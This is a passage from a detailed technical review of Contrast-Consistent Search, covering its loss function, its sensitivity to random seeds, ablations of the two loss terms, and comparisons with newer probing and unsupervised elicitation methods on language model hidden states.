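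Schouten and Bloem provide the clearest evidence that the loss can matter. They trained probes on layer 16 of Llama-2-7B, using the hidden state either at the answer token or at the full stop after it. The table shows accuracy in percent for the five datasets on which CCS was most reliable. The CCS figures are medians over 30 seeds.

| Dataset | CCS, answer | Top component, answer | CCS, full stop | Top component, full stop |
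|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 | 100 | 92 | 56 |
| Spanish vocabulary | 99 | 98 | 99 | 99 |
| Cities | 99 | 99 | 98 | 51 |
| Amazon reviews | 94 | 94 | 93 | 53 |
| Film reviews | 87 | 87 | 88 | 87 |

The two methods had nearly the same accuracy at the answer token. At the full stop, the top-component method dropped almost to chance on three datasets, while CCS stayed above 90%. In those three cases, the differences still contained information about truth, but in later components rather than the first, and someone without labels would not know which component to use. The second component classified the statements about cities with 97% accuracy and the Amazon reviews with 92%, and the fourth classified the comparisons with 94%.

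Schouten and Bloem's own closed-form methods, which also reward consistency but don't use gradient descent, scored between 93% and 99% on the same three datasets. This suggests that the difference comes from consistency rather than a side effect of CCS training. Emmons's argument therefore fits the original test, where every text ended with the answer, but a consistency requirement can still pick out truth when another feature dominates the differences.

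### Untrained probes as a baseline

Testing untrained probes is another way to separate the contribution of the pairs from that of the loss. Roger measured the accuracy of probes with the random starting weights that CCS uses, on UnifiedQA and GPT-J. On some of the easy datasets, these probes averaged 75%. CCS and logistic regression both did better, so training improves accuracy, but by much less than a comparison with 50% would suggest.

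The choice of sign partly explains the accuracy of random probes. They would average 50% without it, but choosing the sign turns a probe that gets 20% of the questions right into one that gets 80% right.

A simplified model shows how salient truth has to be for this to produce 75%. Suppose truth shifts each difference by a fixed amount along one direction, while everything else scatters the differences like random noise over many directions. Let r² be the variance due to truth divided by the total variance of the noise. The average accuracy of a random probe, after choosing the sign, is then

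1/2 + arctan(r)/π

If truth accounts for half of the variance, r is 1 and random probes average 75% accuracy. If it accounts for a tenth, r is 1/3 and they average about 60%. In the same model, a probe that points along the truth direction is almost perfect, because only a small part of the noise falls on any single direction. A trained probe can therefore be much more accurate than random probes that average 75%, and that average is a sign that truth dominates the differences in those datasets.

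Collin Burns made a similar point in reply to Roger, calling the result additional evidence that accurate directions can be quite salient. Burns agreed that future work should use random probes as a baseline but disputed the description of CCS as better "not by a huge margin", since going from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts the error rate fivefold, from 25% to 5%. Burns also doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets, and recalled an earlier check in one narrow setting where they performed close to chance.

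Both points have merit. Roger chose datasets on which logistic regression can reach 90%. Truth has to be easy to read in such datasets, which favours high scores for random probes. But the original results don't show how much of the 71.2% came from training, because Burns and colleagues didn't measure untrained probes on their ten datasets. In separate experiments, Fry and colleagues' random probes averaged 64%, which suggests that the contrast pairs and the choice of sign could account for a good part of the gap between 50% and 71.2%.

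### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

More recent tests use newer models and harder tasks, and CCS usually does worse than the best alternative. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), which Burns co-authored, compares CCS with the researchers' own method, *internal coherence maximization*, which also needs no labels. This method searches for a set of true/false labels in which the language model can predict each label from all the others. The labels must also obey simple rules, such as that two different answers to a maths problem cannot both be correct. The researchers then train the model on these labels.

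| Task | CCS | Internal coherence maximization |
|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K) | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| Judging answers that may repeat common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 63.0% | 90.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 53.0% | 68.0% |

CCS had the benefit of its best layer and sign in this comparison. But the rival method uses the model's output probabilities and changes the model's weights rather than training a probe, so the result doesn't isolate a weakness in the CCS loss. It does show that these models could do much better without labels than CCS did, especially on TruthfulQA.

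Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues compared CCS with probes trained on an easy task with labels (*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, 2026). The easy task was judging whether one number is larger than another, and the hard task was telling harmless sequences of ten computer commands from ones that download and run malware. With Llama 3.1 8B and a balanced training set, CCS reached an AUROC of 0.75, while the probe trained on the easy task reached 0.67. The set-up favoured CCS somewhat, because they used the layer where CCS had worked best on maths problems and chose CCS's sign to maximise the AUROC.

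The easy-task probe improved to 0.87 on the larger Llama 3.1 70B. It wasn't trained on the command sequences, so the number of malicious ones didn't affect it. When at least 99% of the training sequences were harmless, no other method that Canavan and colleagues tested exceeded 0.75 on either model. A few labels on an unrelated easy task can work better than a consistency rule applied to the hard task, at least when the model is large enough for the probe to transfer from the easy task to the hard one.

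CCS has also become a standard baseline for detecting hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements in a model's output, though it is less naturally suited to this than to yes-or-no questions. In *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), a study of medical hallucinations, CCS had AUROCs of 0.72, 0.75, 0.74 and 0.63, while the study's own probes ranged from 0.77 to 0.86 across models.

Scores from different hallucination studies are hard to compare because each study tends to use its own models, prompts and rules for deciding what counts as false. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested CCS and 15 other detectors on 17 datasets under one procedure, using training labels instead of test labels to fix the sign of CCS. Across all the detectors, access to a model's hidden states raised the best achievable performance but didn't reliably improve detection, and a detector's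 effectiveness depended on the task and the model.

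## What happens when the probe is trained by gradient descent?

Gradient descent usually lowers the CCS training loss easily, but the resulting probe can depend heavily on the random starting weights. A probe can also fit its training pairs closely and then give contradictory scores on new pairs. People may call either result a failure to converge, a phrase that can mean four different things.

| Problem | What a researcher would see | Evidence in CCS |
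|---|---|---|
| The loss stalls | Training loss stops falling while it is still high | Very little |
| Seeds disagree | Runs with different starting weights end in different probes | Several independent experiments |
| The fit doesn't carry over | Training loss is low, but loss or accuracy on held-out questions is poor | Clear for loss, weaker for accuracy |
| The weights keep growing | Weights get larger for as long as training continues | Follows from the formula, with indirect experimental support |

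There is little sign that CCS fails because its training loss stalls. Burns and colleagues chose their learning rate of 0.01 because it consistently led to a low training loss. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), a study of models that answer differently depending on which character the prompt names, replaced the usual optimiser with L-BFGS. Training converged faster, but early tests showed no significant change in AUROC. If unfinished optimisation were the problem, a better optimiser should have improved the results.

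The total loss also stays below 2, because both scores in a pair lie between 0 and 1, which keeps the consistency loss and the confidence loss each below 1. A learning rate that is too high could still make the loss jump around, and a numerical error could produce invalid values. Published accounts of CCS training, from Burns and colleagues to Schouten and Bloem, mention neither problem.

### The shape of the loss

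A useful reference point is a probe that ignores its input. If all its weights are zero, the bias alone determines the score, and every text gets the same score k. The loss on every pair is then

(2k − 1)² + k²

A probe that gives the same output k for every input has a loss of 0.25 at k = 0.5. Its loss is lowest at k = 0.4, where the consistency loss is 0.04 and the confidence loss is 0.16, for a total of 0.2. Roger uses this figure as a benchmark in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, since a trained probe with a loss above 0.2 does worse on its own objective than the best constant probe. The formula in the post's footnote has a misprint, but the result is right.

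The best constant is 0.4 rather than 0.5 because the original confidence loss rewards scores near 0 but not scores near 1. Farquhar and colleagues saw no reason to want this downward bias and replaced the confidence loss with

min(p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)²

which measures how close either score comes to either extreme. Consider the scores (0.9, 0.4) and their mirror image (0.1, 0.6). The original loss is 0.25 for one and 0.10 for the other, while the corrected loss is 0.10 for both. Among constant probes, 0.4 and 0.6 are now equally good, and the lowest loss is still 0.2. Schouten and Bloem adopted the correction too. Both teams still found that results depended on the seed, so the downward bias can't be the main cause of that problem.

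A constant probe provides a baseline loss, but gradient descent does not get stuck there. If the weights move slightly away from zero, the totals inside the sigmoid still average to the bias because the hidden states are centred, so the consistency loss barely changes. The confidence loss, however, depends on the lower score in each pair, which falls as the two scores move apart. Near k = 0.4, the loss falls by about 0.096 times the average gap between a pair's totals. Moving the weights along any direction in which the two texts differ therefore reduces the loss, even if that direction is unrelated to truth.

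The loss surface as a whole is *non-convex*. On a convex surface, the loss halfway between two probes is never higher than the average of their losses. This fails for CCS even in the earlier example with two-entry hidden states. The probes with weights (0, 2) and (0, −2) each have a loss of 0.014, but the probe halfway between them, with weights (0, 0), has a loss of 0.25. The surface therefore has at least two valleys separated by a ridge, one for the probe that marks true statements as true and one for its mirror image.

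Reaching the mirrored minimum does no harm, since the sign has to be settled afterwards anyway. Other minima are a problem because they divide the questions into different groups. In logistic regression, the label determines which of the two scores should fall. The confidence loss in CCS instead pushes down whichever score is already lower, which tends to widen the initial gap between them. The random starting weights determine which score in each pair starts lower. The consistency loss and the shared weights can reverse many of these initial orderings during training, but the final grouping isn't guaranteed to be the same from every start.

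### Why the weights keep growing

A sigmoid approaches 0 and 1 without ever reaching them. However well a probe fits a pair, larger weights would move the scores closer to the extremes and lower the loss a little more. Schouten and Bloem point out that the confidence loss reaches its minimum only when the totals are infinite. The effect of multiplying all the weights by 2 or 4 depends on where the two totals lie:

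| Totals for the pair | Loss | Loss with weights doubled | Loss with weights quadrupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and −2 | 0.014 | 0.0003 | 0.0000001 |
| 3 and −1 | 0.12 | 0.028 | 0.0006 |
| 3 and 1 | 1.00 | 1.55 | 1.93 |

The pair with totals of 3 and −1 breaks the consistency rule, and the loss penalises this when the weights are small. When the weights are large, one score is very close to 1 and the other very close to 0, so the penalty almost disappears. As the weights grow, the totals no longer need to be equal and opposite but only to have opposite signs, which is much easier to satisfy by accident.

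When both totals in a pair have the same sign, as with 3 and 1, larger weights raise the loss, so these pairs limit how large the weights grow during training. Once every training pair has totals of opposite signs, the loss no longer limits the weights, and it approaches its lowest possible value, zero, only as they grow to infinity.

In practice, training ends first. AdamW normally moves each weight by at most about the learning rate per step, so 1,000 steps at 0.01 can move a weight about 10 units from its starting value. The limit is about 1 at the lower learning rate that Farquhar and colleagues used for their largest model. The final weights therefore depend partly on the training schedule, and training for longer would lower the loss without necessarily finding a better direction.

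Weight decay also limits weight growth. With the original settings, AdamW multiplies the weights by 0.9999 at each step, which alone would shrink them by about 10% over the whole run. Although this decay is weak, Roger found that removing it made the loss on held-out questions much worse and reduced accuracy somewhat. This is indirect evidence that weight growth matters in real runs as well as in the formula.

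### Fitting the training pairs proves little

A linear probe on GPT-J's hidden states can reproduce almost any set of coin-flip answers to 600 training questions with almost no CCS loss. Each question imposes two equations on the probe's weights. The weighted sum of the hidden state's entries should equal some number c for the "Yes" text and −c for the "No" text, and the coin flip determines whether c is positive or negative. That makes 1,200 equations. The hidden states have 4,096 entries, so the probe has 4,096 weights, which is enough to satisfy the equations unless the hidden states happen to be linearly dependent.

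Centring makes the "Yes" states sum to zero, so the numbers c must also sum to zero. This rules out giving every question the same answer. Any other set of answers remains possible, because the values of c can differ in size between questions. Multiplying the resulting weights by a large enough number then brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero.

Schouten and Bloem note that probing datasets often have fewer examples than the hidden states have dimensions. A low training loss then shows only that the probe has enough weights to fit the data. It is not evidence that the probe has found truth, or even a feature that the model represents.

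The original training sets had about 5,400 pairs, too many for a probe to fit arbitrary labels exactly on every pair. But those pairs came from only 600 questions, and nine versions of one question constrain a probe much less than nine different questions would. Probes could therefore still overfit, and Roger's measurements show that they did.

### Held-out loss and accuracy come apart

In Roger's experiments on UnifiedQA and GPT-J with ten seeds, the loss on held-out questions was sometimes above 0.2, but accuracy stayed high.

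The clearest example is from COPA, a dataset about everyday causes and effects. In a histogram from the paper by Burns and colleagues, most of a UnifiedQA probe's averaged predictions on COPA were close to 0 or 1. The histogram covered training questions, a detail missing from the first version of the paper. When Roger repeated the experiment, the held-out questions produced an extra bump around 0.5. The average is near 0.5 when both texts in a pair get high scores or both get low ones, so the probe was often classifying "Yes" and "No" as both true or both false.

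Such a probe can still choose the right answer, because the prediction depends only on which text scores higher. If the total is 12 for the true text and 4 for the false one, the loss is 1.93, close to the maximum, but the prediction is correct. If 15% of held-out pairs looked like this and the probe classified the rest correctly with zero loss, the average loss would be 0.29 and the accuracy 100%.

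Roger concludes that CCS is accurate because it locates the part of the hidden states that carries information about truth, not because it finds a direction that behaves like truth. Roger recommends using more training data or stronger regularisation (pressure to keep the weights small) to find such a direction.

Burns replied that the distinction between training and held-out questions isn't particularly important for an unsupervised method. CCS needs no labels, so a researcher who wants answers to questions humans can't answer can include those questions in the training set. Burns sees CCS mainly as a way to sort statements into two groups, treats transfer to new questions as a secondary benefit, and considers accuracy quite a bit more important than loss. Another commenter objected that most papers on unsupervised learning have a test set, and that the gap Roger found illustrates why.

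Burns's argument is reasonable if the aim is to answer a fixed list of questions, but it makes problems with the probe harder to notice. A researcher can compute the CCS loss even on questions without known answers, where accuracy can't be measured. A high loss on held-out questions shows that the probe's answers contradict each other. If those questions are in the training set, the probe can fit them, and this warning disappears even if its answers are no better. A high held-out loss can show that a probe's scores don't behave like probabilities, but not that its answers are wrong, since Roger's probes had both high held-out losses and high accuracy.

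### How much the seed matters

Schouten and Bloem's experiment on Llama-2-7B, with 30 seeds and nine datasets, is the most systematic test of random starts. On five datasets, almost every seed gave nearly the same accuracy. On the other four (SNLI, RTE, COPA and EntailmentBank), accuracy varied more between seeds for at least one of the two tokens tested. SNLI and RTE ask whether one sentence follows from another. Amazon reviews are included here for comparison.

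The researchers published two summaries of their results, one with means and standard deviations and one with the lowest, median and highest accuracy. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Token | Mean ± standard deviation | Lowest / median / highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | Answer | 93 ± 0 | 94 / 94 / 94 |
| EntailmentBank | Answer | 79 ± 10 | 84 / 86 / 87 |
| SNLI | Answer | 71 ± 14 | 49 / 86 / 90 |
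| COPA | Answer | 59 ± 6 | 51 / 55 / 68 |
| RTE | Answer | 54 ± 6 | 46 / 50 / 61 |
| Amazon reviews | Full stop | 93 ± 0 | 92 / 93 / 93 |
| EntailmentBank | Full stop | 82 ± 16 | 48 / 93 / 94 |
| SNLI | Full stop | 85 ± 6 | 81 / 85 / 93 |
| COPA | Full stop | 48 ± 2 | 47 / 47 / 52 |
| RTE | Full stop | 54 ± 7 | 45 / 57 / 68 |

The two summaries cannot describe the same runs. For EntailmentBank at the answer token, the mean accuracy in one is 79%, but the lowest accuracy in the other is 84%. The exact spread for each dataset is therefore uncertain, although both summaries show large differences between seeds for SNLI at the answer token and EntailmentBank at the full stop.

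On SNLI, the seeds seem to fall into two groups. If both summaries are right for that dataset, about half of the seeds reached at least 86%, and the other half must have averaged between 52% and 56% to bring the mean down to 71%. Someone who trained a single probe would have had about an even chance of getting a nearly useless one. Accuracy on RTE also varies, but even the best seed at the answer token reached only 61%, so more restarts wouldn't have solved the problem. Schouten and Bloem link the unreliable results to datasets whose pairs differ in more than one feature.

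CCS results also varied between runs in other experiments. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes 100 CCS runs on the middle layer of Gemma 3, using simple factual questions. In 70 runs, the probe classified at least 90% of the held-out questions correctly. The researchers discarded the other 30, which they could do only because they had labels. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS varied more between seeds than principal component analysis or k-means, a standard clustering method, on layer 30 of the Chinchilla language model. In some of their experiments, the probe found truth with some seeds and a distracting feature with others. When EleutherAI, an open research group, introduced its VINC-S method in 2024, it warned that results varied between runs, datasets and models, and that finding a good probe might take many attempts.

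Fry and colleagues compared the probes' weights directly. They trained 20 probes for each combination of model and dataset and measured the cosine similarity between their directions. This is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, and it came to about 0.02 for random directions in these models. The average for CCS probes was 0.78, but it fell to 0.53 for GPT-Neo. High similarity did not guarantee accuracy, as four of the cases show:

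| Model and dataset | Similarity between CCS probes | CCS accuracy | Supervised accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, Amazon reviews | 0.95 | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| UnifiedQA decoder, BoolQ | 0.99 | 97.8% | 98.5% |
| UnifiedQA encoder, RTE | 0.97 | 51.8% | 70.5% |
| GPT-Neo, Amazon reviews | 0.30 | 59.5% | 88.0% |

On RTE, the UnifiedQA encoder probes from different seeds converged on almost exactly the same direction, but it was barely more accurate than guessing. Agreement between seeds shows that training is reproducible, but the result can still be wrong. Disagreement is more informative because it means at least some of the probes missed what the others found, unless their different directions give the same answers.

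Two probes can have a cosine similarity of zero and still give mostly the same answers. Roger trained a series of probes on UnifiedQA, forcing each new direction to be at right angles to all the previous ones, and average accuracy had dropped only slightly after 20 rounds. Burns suggested that this happens because, if true and false statements form two well-separated clusters in a space with many dimensions, many different boundaries can separate them. Comparing the probes' answers question by question, which Fry and colleagues propose for future work, would be a better test than cosine similarity of whether two seeds have found the same thing.

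In Roger's experiments, unconstrained probes trained from ten different seeds converged to roughly the same direction. Roger measured this only on datasets where the probes were accurate, so it matches Schouten and Bloem's results on their more reliable datasets but is little evidence about the others.

Results from Wen and colleagues seem to contradict the rest. They used the original training settings and reported a spread of only 0.001 to 0.003 around their CCS accuracies, although accuracy changed a lot from layer to layer. The spread may be small partly because the original procedure keeps one run out of ten. If the spread describes selected probes, it could be tiny even when individual runs differ widely. The probes were also not accurate on every task. When choosing the more helpful and harmless reply, CCS was right 53.0% of the time, with a spread of 0.003.

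### Does the lowest loss pick the best probe?

Burns and colleagues dealt with unlucky starts by training ten times and keeping the run with the lowest loss. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes this as best practice. Restarts make it likely that at least one probe is good. If 70% of runs succeed, as they did on Gemma 3, the chance that ten independent runs all fail is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. The remaining problem is to recognise a good run without labels.

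Choosing the run with the lowest loss can rule out a bad run if that run also fits the training pairs badly. It is much less useful when every run fits them well. Suppose one probe separates statements by truth and gives totals of 4 and −4 on every training pair, while another separates them by an arbitrary grouping and gives totals of 6 and −6. Their losses are about 0.0003 and 0.000006, so the rule selects the arbitrary probe because its totals are larger, which has nothing to do with truth.

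Fry and colleagues also kept the lowest-loss run out of ten, and their results show that this run can be inaccurate. For the UnifiedQA encoder on BoolQ, it was right on 52% of questions, while principal component analysis reached 78%. For DeBERTa on news topics, the figures were 50% and 83%. Untrained probes with random weights averaged 60% and 65% in the same two cases, so training reduced accuracy even as it lowered the loss.

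Fry and colleagues don't give accuracies for the other nine runs, so one of them may have produced a better probe than the one the rule selected. However, the average similarity between CCS probes was 0.81 in the first case and 0.70 in the second, so most runs probably ended near the same wrong direction, and choosing a different one would not have helped much.

Loss can also mislead researchers who use it to choose between sets of hidden states. Burns and colleagues used hidden states from the encoder or the decoder, whichever generally gave the lower loss, and for UnifiedQA they used the encoder. Their average accuracy was similar either way, at 82.1% with the encoder and 81.0% with the decoder. In the smaller UnifiedQA model that Fry and colleagues tested, the decoder was much better, at 83% against 69%. On BoolQ, the encoder probe was close to guessing and the decoder probe was almost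 perfect, but the decoder probe's scores clustered around 0.5. A pair with two scores of 0.5 has a loss of 0.25, so researchers choosing by loss would probably have picked the worse probe.

*A Little Confidence Goes a Long Way* (2024) instead trains a group of unsupervised probes and selects among them by a measure of confidence. The BoolQ result is a reason for caution about this rule too, because the encoder probe was the more confident of the two.

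Picking the best seed is difficult even with labels. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) trained supervised probes with many seeds and kept the one with the lowest loss on a labelled validation set, but another seed often did much better on the test set. The paper suggests that a better mix of validation data might narrow the gap. It also reports that a better probe architecture reduced the test loss by more than 13 times as much as seed selection did. Picking a seed is harder for CCS because its selection rule uses neither labels nor held-out questions.

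Schouten and Bloem report the accuracies but not the loss of each run, so we can't tell from their results whether the original selection rule would have found the good probes. A direct test would compare the final loss and accuracy of every seed on the same dataset. SNLI would be a good candidate because accuracy ranged from 49% to 90% across seeds in their experiment. If the accurate seeds also had the lowest losses, ten restarts would be enough for that dataset.

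## What does each half of the loss do?

Burns and colleagues added the confidence loss to rule out a probe that scores every text 0.5, but an experiment by Schouten and Bloem suggests that the loss does much more. Probes trained with the confidence loss alone were almost as accurate as full CCS, while probes trained with the consistency loss alone did poorly, even when the researchers blocked the 0.5 solution by other means.

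### Removing one half at a time

A probe without a bias scores every training text 0.5 if its weights are all zero or if they point in a direction along which the training states don't vary. Small datasets leave many such directions. A thousand training texts span at most 1,000 of the 4,096 dimensions in Llama-2-7B's hidden states, so every centred training state is zero in at least 3,096 dimensions. These dimensions form the *null space* of the data.

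Schouten and Bloem closed off both routes by fixing the length of the weight vector at 1 and removing the null space before training. They then trained probes with one or both loss terms on the five datasets where CCS was most reliable. The table gives mean accuracy and standard deviation across seeds, in percent.

| Dataset | Both terms | Confidence only | Consistency only | Consistency only, restricted | Both terms, restricted |
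|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 1 | 66 ± 11 | 59 ± 7 | 100 ± 0 |
| Spanish vocabulary | 99 ± 0 | 96 ± 8 | 64 ± 13 | 74 ± 14 | 99 ± 0 |
| Cities | 99 ± 0 | 98 ± 4 | 70 ± 14 | 67 ± 12 | 99 ± 0 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 ± 0 | 94 ± 0 | 67 ± 9 | 64 ± 9 | 94 ± 0 |
| Film reviews | 87 ± 0 | 81 ± 9 | 60 ± 6 | 58 ± 7 | 87 ± 1 |

Averaged over the five datasets, accuracy was 96% with both terms, 94% with only the confidence loss and 65% with only the consistency loss. The 65% is close to the 64% that Fry and colleagues measured for untrained probes, though on other models and datasets. The restrictions didn't help the consistency-only probes, which averaged 65% with unit-length weights, 68% without the null space and 64% with both changes. The last column shows that the restrictions themselves didn't harm accuracy, and that a CCS probe can be accurate without ever-growing weights,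 at least on these datasets.

Removing the consistency loss lowered accuracy on film reviews by 6 points and made results on three datasets vary noticeably between seeds.

Two features of the set-up favoured the confidence loss. First, the accuracies in the first column match those for the answer token, where the top-component method also did as well as CCS. Removing the consistency loss might have done much more harm at the full stop, where the top-component method fell to near chance on three datasets. Second, the probes had no bias term, so the inputs to the sigmoid average zero on centred data and training can't push every score towards 0. Burns and colleagues called both loss terms necessary because of that shortcut.

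Schouten and Bloem initially wondered whether the two-part loss caused the differences between seeds. The ablation doesn't settle that, because it left out the four datasets on which full CCS was unreliable.

### Why consistency alone finds so little

The consistency loss depends on the absolute size of the totals, so a probe can make it small simply by choosing a direction along which nothing much happens. Compare two directions, judged on one pair each:

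| Direction | Totals for the pair | Scores | Consistency loss | Relative measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separates the texts | 3 and −2 | 0.95 and 0.12 | 0.005 | 0.08 |
| Barely varies | 0.02 and 0.01 | 0.505 and 0.5025 | 0.00006 | 1.8 |

The upper direction puts the two texts on opposite sides, as a truth direction should. The lower one puts both on the same side, yet its consistency loss is about 90 times smaller, because both scores are close to 0.5 and their sum is therefore close to 1.

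This explains why the two restrictions failed. Removing the null space eliminates directions with no variation but leaves directions with very little variation. Fixing the length of the weights doesn't help either, because the totals also depend on how far the hidden states spread along the chosen direction.

Schouten and Bloem conclude that what matters is *relative contrast consistency*: the sum of a pair's totals should be small compared with the totals themselves. If a and b are the totals for the two texts, one way to measure this is

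mean((a + b)²) / mean(a² + b²)

The ratio is 0 when the totals are always equal and opposite, 1 when they are unrelated and 2 when they are always identical. Multiplying the weights by any number does not change the ratio. The last column of the table gives the ratio for each pair, and the upper direction does much better by this measure.

The CCS loss contains no such ratio, but according to Schouten and Bloem, the confidence loss partly makes up for its absence. The confidence loss is small only when at least one total in each pair is far from zero. Suppose the weights have length 2. Along a direction where the states typically lie 3 units from the centre, the totals are around 6 and −6, and the confidence loss is about 0.000006. Where the states lie only 0.1 units away, the totals are around 0.2 and −0.2, and the loss is about 0.20. Training therefore moves away from directions that are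 consistent only because the states lie close to the centre along them.

However, the confidence loss favours high variance whatever its source. If the hidden states vary more with the question's topic than with truth, the confidence loss favours the topic, and only the consistency loss counteracts this. Schouten and Bloem therefore call the confidence loss an imperfect way to get relative consistency, which they went on to solve for directly.

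### The pull towards high variance

To check this account, Schouten and Bloem measured how much of a trained probe's weight vector lies within the space spanned by the first few principal components of the hidden states. The measure is 0 if the vector is at right angles to all of these components and 1 if it lies entirely within the space. They used film reviews and averaged the results over 30 seeds. Probes trained only for consistency had almost no overlap with these components, and adding the confidence loss increased the overlap. Probes trained only for confidence had an average cosine similarity of more than 0.5 with the first component, whereas a random direction in 4,096 dimensions would average about 0.01.

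A short calculation shows where the pull comes from. Take a probe with no bias and with weights w = εv, where v has length 1 and ε is a small positive number. Near zero the sigmoid is almost a straight line, σ(z) ≈ 1/2 + z/4. Substituting this into the consistency loss for one pair gives

(ε²/16) · (v·(x⁺ + x⁻))²

which contains ε², so to first order the consistency loss doesn't change as the weights leave zero. The original confidence loss becomes

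1/4 + (ε/4) · min(v·x⁺, v·x⁻)

The smaller of two numbers equals half their sum minus half the distance between them. Centring makes the sums average zero over the training set, which leaves only the distances:

mean confidence loss ≈ 1/4 − (ε/8) · mean |v·(x⁺ − x⁻)|

The loss therefore falls fastest along the direction in which the two texts of a pair differ most. The top-component method uses nearly the same criterion, but averages the squares of these differences instead of their sizes. This helps explain why Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods give similar answers.

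The symmetric confidence loss, which both Farquhar and colleagues and Schouten and Bloem used, behaves differently. It depends on whichever total is farther from zero, and the same steps give

1/4 − (ε/8) · mean( |v·(x⁺ − x⁻)| + |v·(x⁺ + x⁻)| )

The extra term rewards variation that the two texts share, such as the length of the review they both contain, exactly as strongly as it rewards a contrast between them. The correction removes the bias towards low scores, but it relies more on the consistency loss to rule out shared variation. It may also have made the confidence-only probes in the ablation worse than they would have been with the original loss, since they could have picked up shared variation instead of truth.

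When a CCS probe's weights are small, the original confidence loss averages sizes rather than squares, so the direction the probe moves in depends on its random start. More starts lead towards a feature with more variance, but not necessarily all of them. Suppose the differences within pairs have two entries, a distractor that is always 3 or −3 and truth, which is always 1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common. The top-component method always picks the distractor. The confidence loss instead pushes the weights along the average of the differences, after flipping the sign of each difference whose weighted sum is negative. If the starting direction is within about 18 degrees of the truth axis, truth alone decides which differences get flipped, so the distractor averages out and the step goes along truth. From any other starting direction, the step goes along the distractor. With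 random starts, about 80% of probes would move towards the distractor and 20% towards truth.

Real training differs from this picture, so the calculation is only a guide. Burns and colleagues start with a weight vector of length 1, and Farquhar and colleagues start with random weights that also give a length of about 1. If each entry of the hidden states has a standard deviation of 1, the starting totals are typically about 1 in size. The straight-line approximation is still fairly accurate there (it gives 0.75 where the sigmoid gives 0.73). But a pair with totals of 1 and 1 has a consistency loss of 0.21, which is no longer negligible, so that term influences the weights from the first step. AdamW also starts by moving every weight by about the same amount instead of following the direction of steepest descent.

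### Changing the balance between the halves

If the confidence loss contributes most to the result, changing the weight on each term should show how much consistency contributes. The top-component method makes this easy to test because the variance it maximises has one part that rewards confidence and another that rewards consistency.

*Contrast pairs drive the empirical performance of contrast consistent search* (Emmons, 2023) offers another explanation for CCS's roughly one-point lead over that method. CCS trains a bias and the simpler methods have none, so the lead might come from the bias rather than the consistency loss. But the bias cancels out of CCS's predictions, so it could matter only by changing which weights training arrives at.

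EleutherAI's VINC-S method weights the two parts separately and includes optional terms for paraphrases and labels. The team fine-tuned models to answer truthfully when the prompt named Alice and to make systematic errors when it named Bob. It then trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. In one version of the test, averaged over all layers, the best settings reached an AUROC of 0.648, and all of them included the variance term and left out negation consistency. Weighting variance and consistency equally, which amounts to the top-component method, reached 0.611. The direction from the average false state to the average true one, computed from labels, reached 0.63.

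In this average, the variance term was important and the consistency term was harmful. The team had expected variance to help little, because nothing about truth implies that it should vary a lot. At the earliest layer where the answer was easy to read, nearly everything worked as long as the variance term was present.

These results match the ablation's finding about variance, but they are weaker evidence against consistency. All the effects were small, and the probes used hidden states from a position that the models' fine-tuning had not covered. EleutherAI's consistency term also differs from the one in CCS because it rewards totals that vary strongly in opposite directions, so a direction along which nothing varies gets no reward. The flaw that Schouten and Bloem identified in the CCS term therefore can't explain why EleutherAI's term made results worse.

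### The midpoint-displacement loss

Fry and colleagues had looked for the balance that CCS itself strikes. Their *midpoint-displacement loss*, published in November 2023, drops the probabilities and works with the geometry of each pair. The midpoint of a pair is (x⁺ + x⁻)/2, which contains what the two texts have in common, and the displacement is x⁺ − x⁻. Schouten and Bloem describe the idea as a trade-off between two angles, whose cosines are

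cos(w, midpoint) = w·(x⁺ + x⁻) / (|w| |x⁺ + x⁻|)

cos(w, displacement) = w·(x⁺ − x⁻) / (|w| |x⁺ − x⁻|)

A good direction is nearly perpendicular to the midpoints, so that shared features cancel, and closely aligned with the displacements. When a direction is perpendicular to a midpoint, the two totals are equal and opposite, so this part corresponds to the consistency loss. Alignment with the displacements takes the role of the confidence loss. A hyper-parameter, a number the researcher sets before training, controls the balance between the two.

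The balance matters because the two goals can conflict even on clean data. Suppose a hidden state has two entries. The first goes up by 1 if the text is true and down by 1 if it is false, and a feature of the question, shared by both texts, adds the same amount to both entries. If that amount is 2, the true text has the state (3, 2) and the false text (1, 2).

| Weights | Totals | Cosine with midpoint | Cosine with displacement |
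|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 1 and −1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| (1, 0) | 3 and 1 | 0.71 | 1 |

The weights (1, −1) remove the shared feature and satisfy the consistency rule exactly. The weights (1, 0) break the rule but point straight from the false text to the true one. Both give the correct answer, since the true text has the higher total either way. But turning the true state into the false one requires subtracting (2, 0), which means moving along (1, 0). Schouten and Bloem therefore distinguish the best direction for classifying from the best direction for intervening on the model. A single direction serves both purposes if the shared feature lies at right angles to truth.

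At one value of the hyper-parameter, Fry and colleagues obtained probes with weights very similar to those of CCS. So the direction that CCS finds can come from a loss that contains no probabilities. The new loss was more accurate at a different value, where its test accuracy was higher than that of CCS, though Fry and colleagues report this improvement over CCS only "tentatively" in their workshop abstract.

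The improvement is hard to use without labels, because comparing the test accuracy of different settings requires knowing the answers. A researcher could tune the balance on questions with known answers and assume that it carries over to the rest. CCS already needs the same kind of assumption to choose its sign.

Schouten and Bloem also argue that the midpoint-displacement loss still favors high-variance directions. It measures a direction's angles to the sums and differences, but it doesn't compare the variation along that direction with how much the hidden states vary there overall.

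### What a score near 0.5 means

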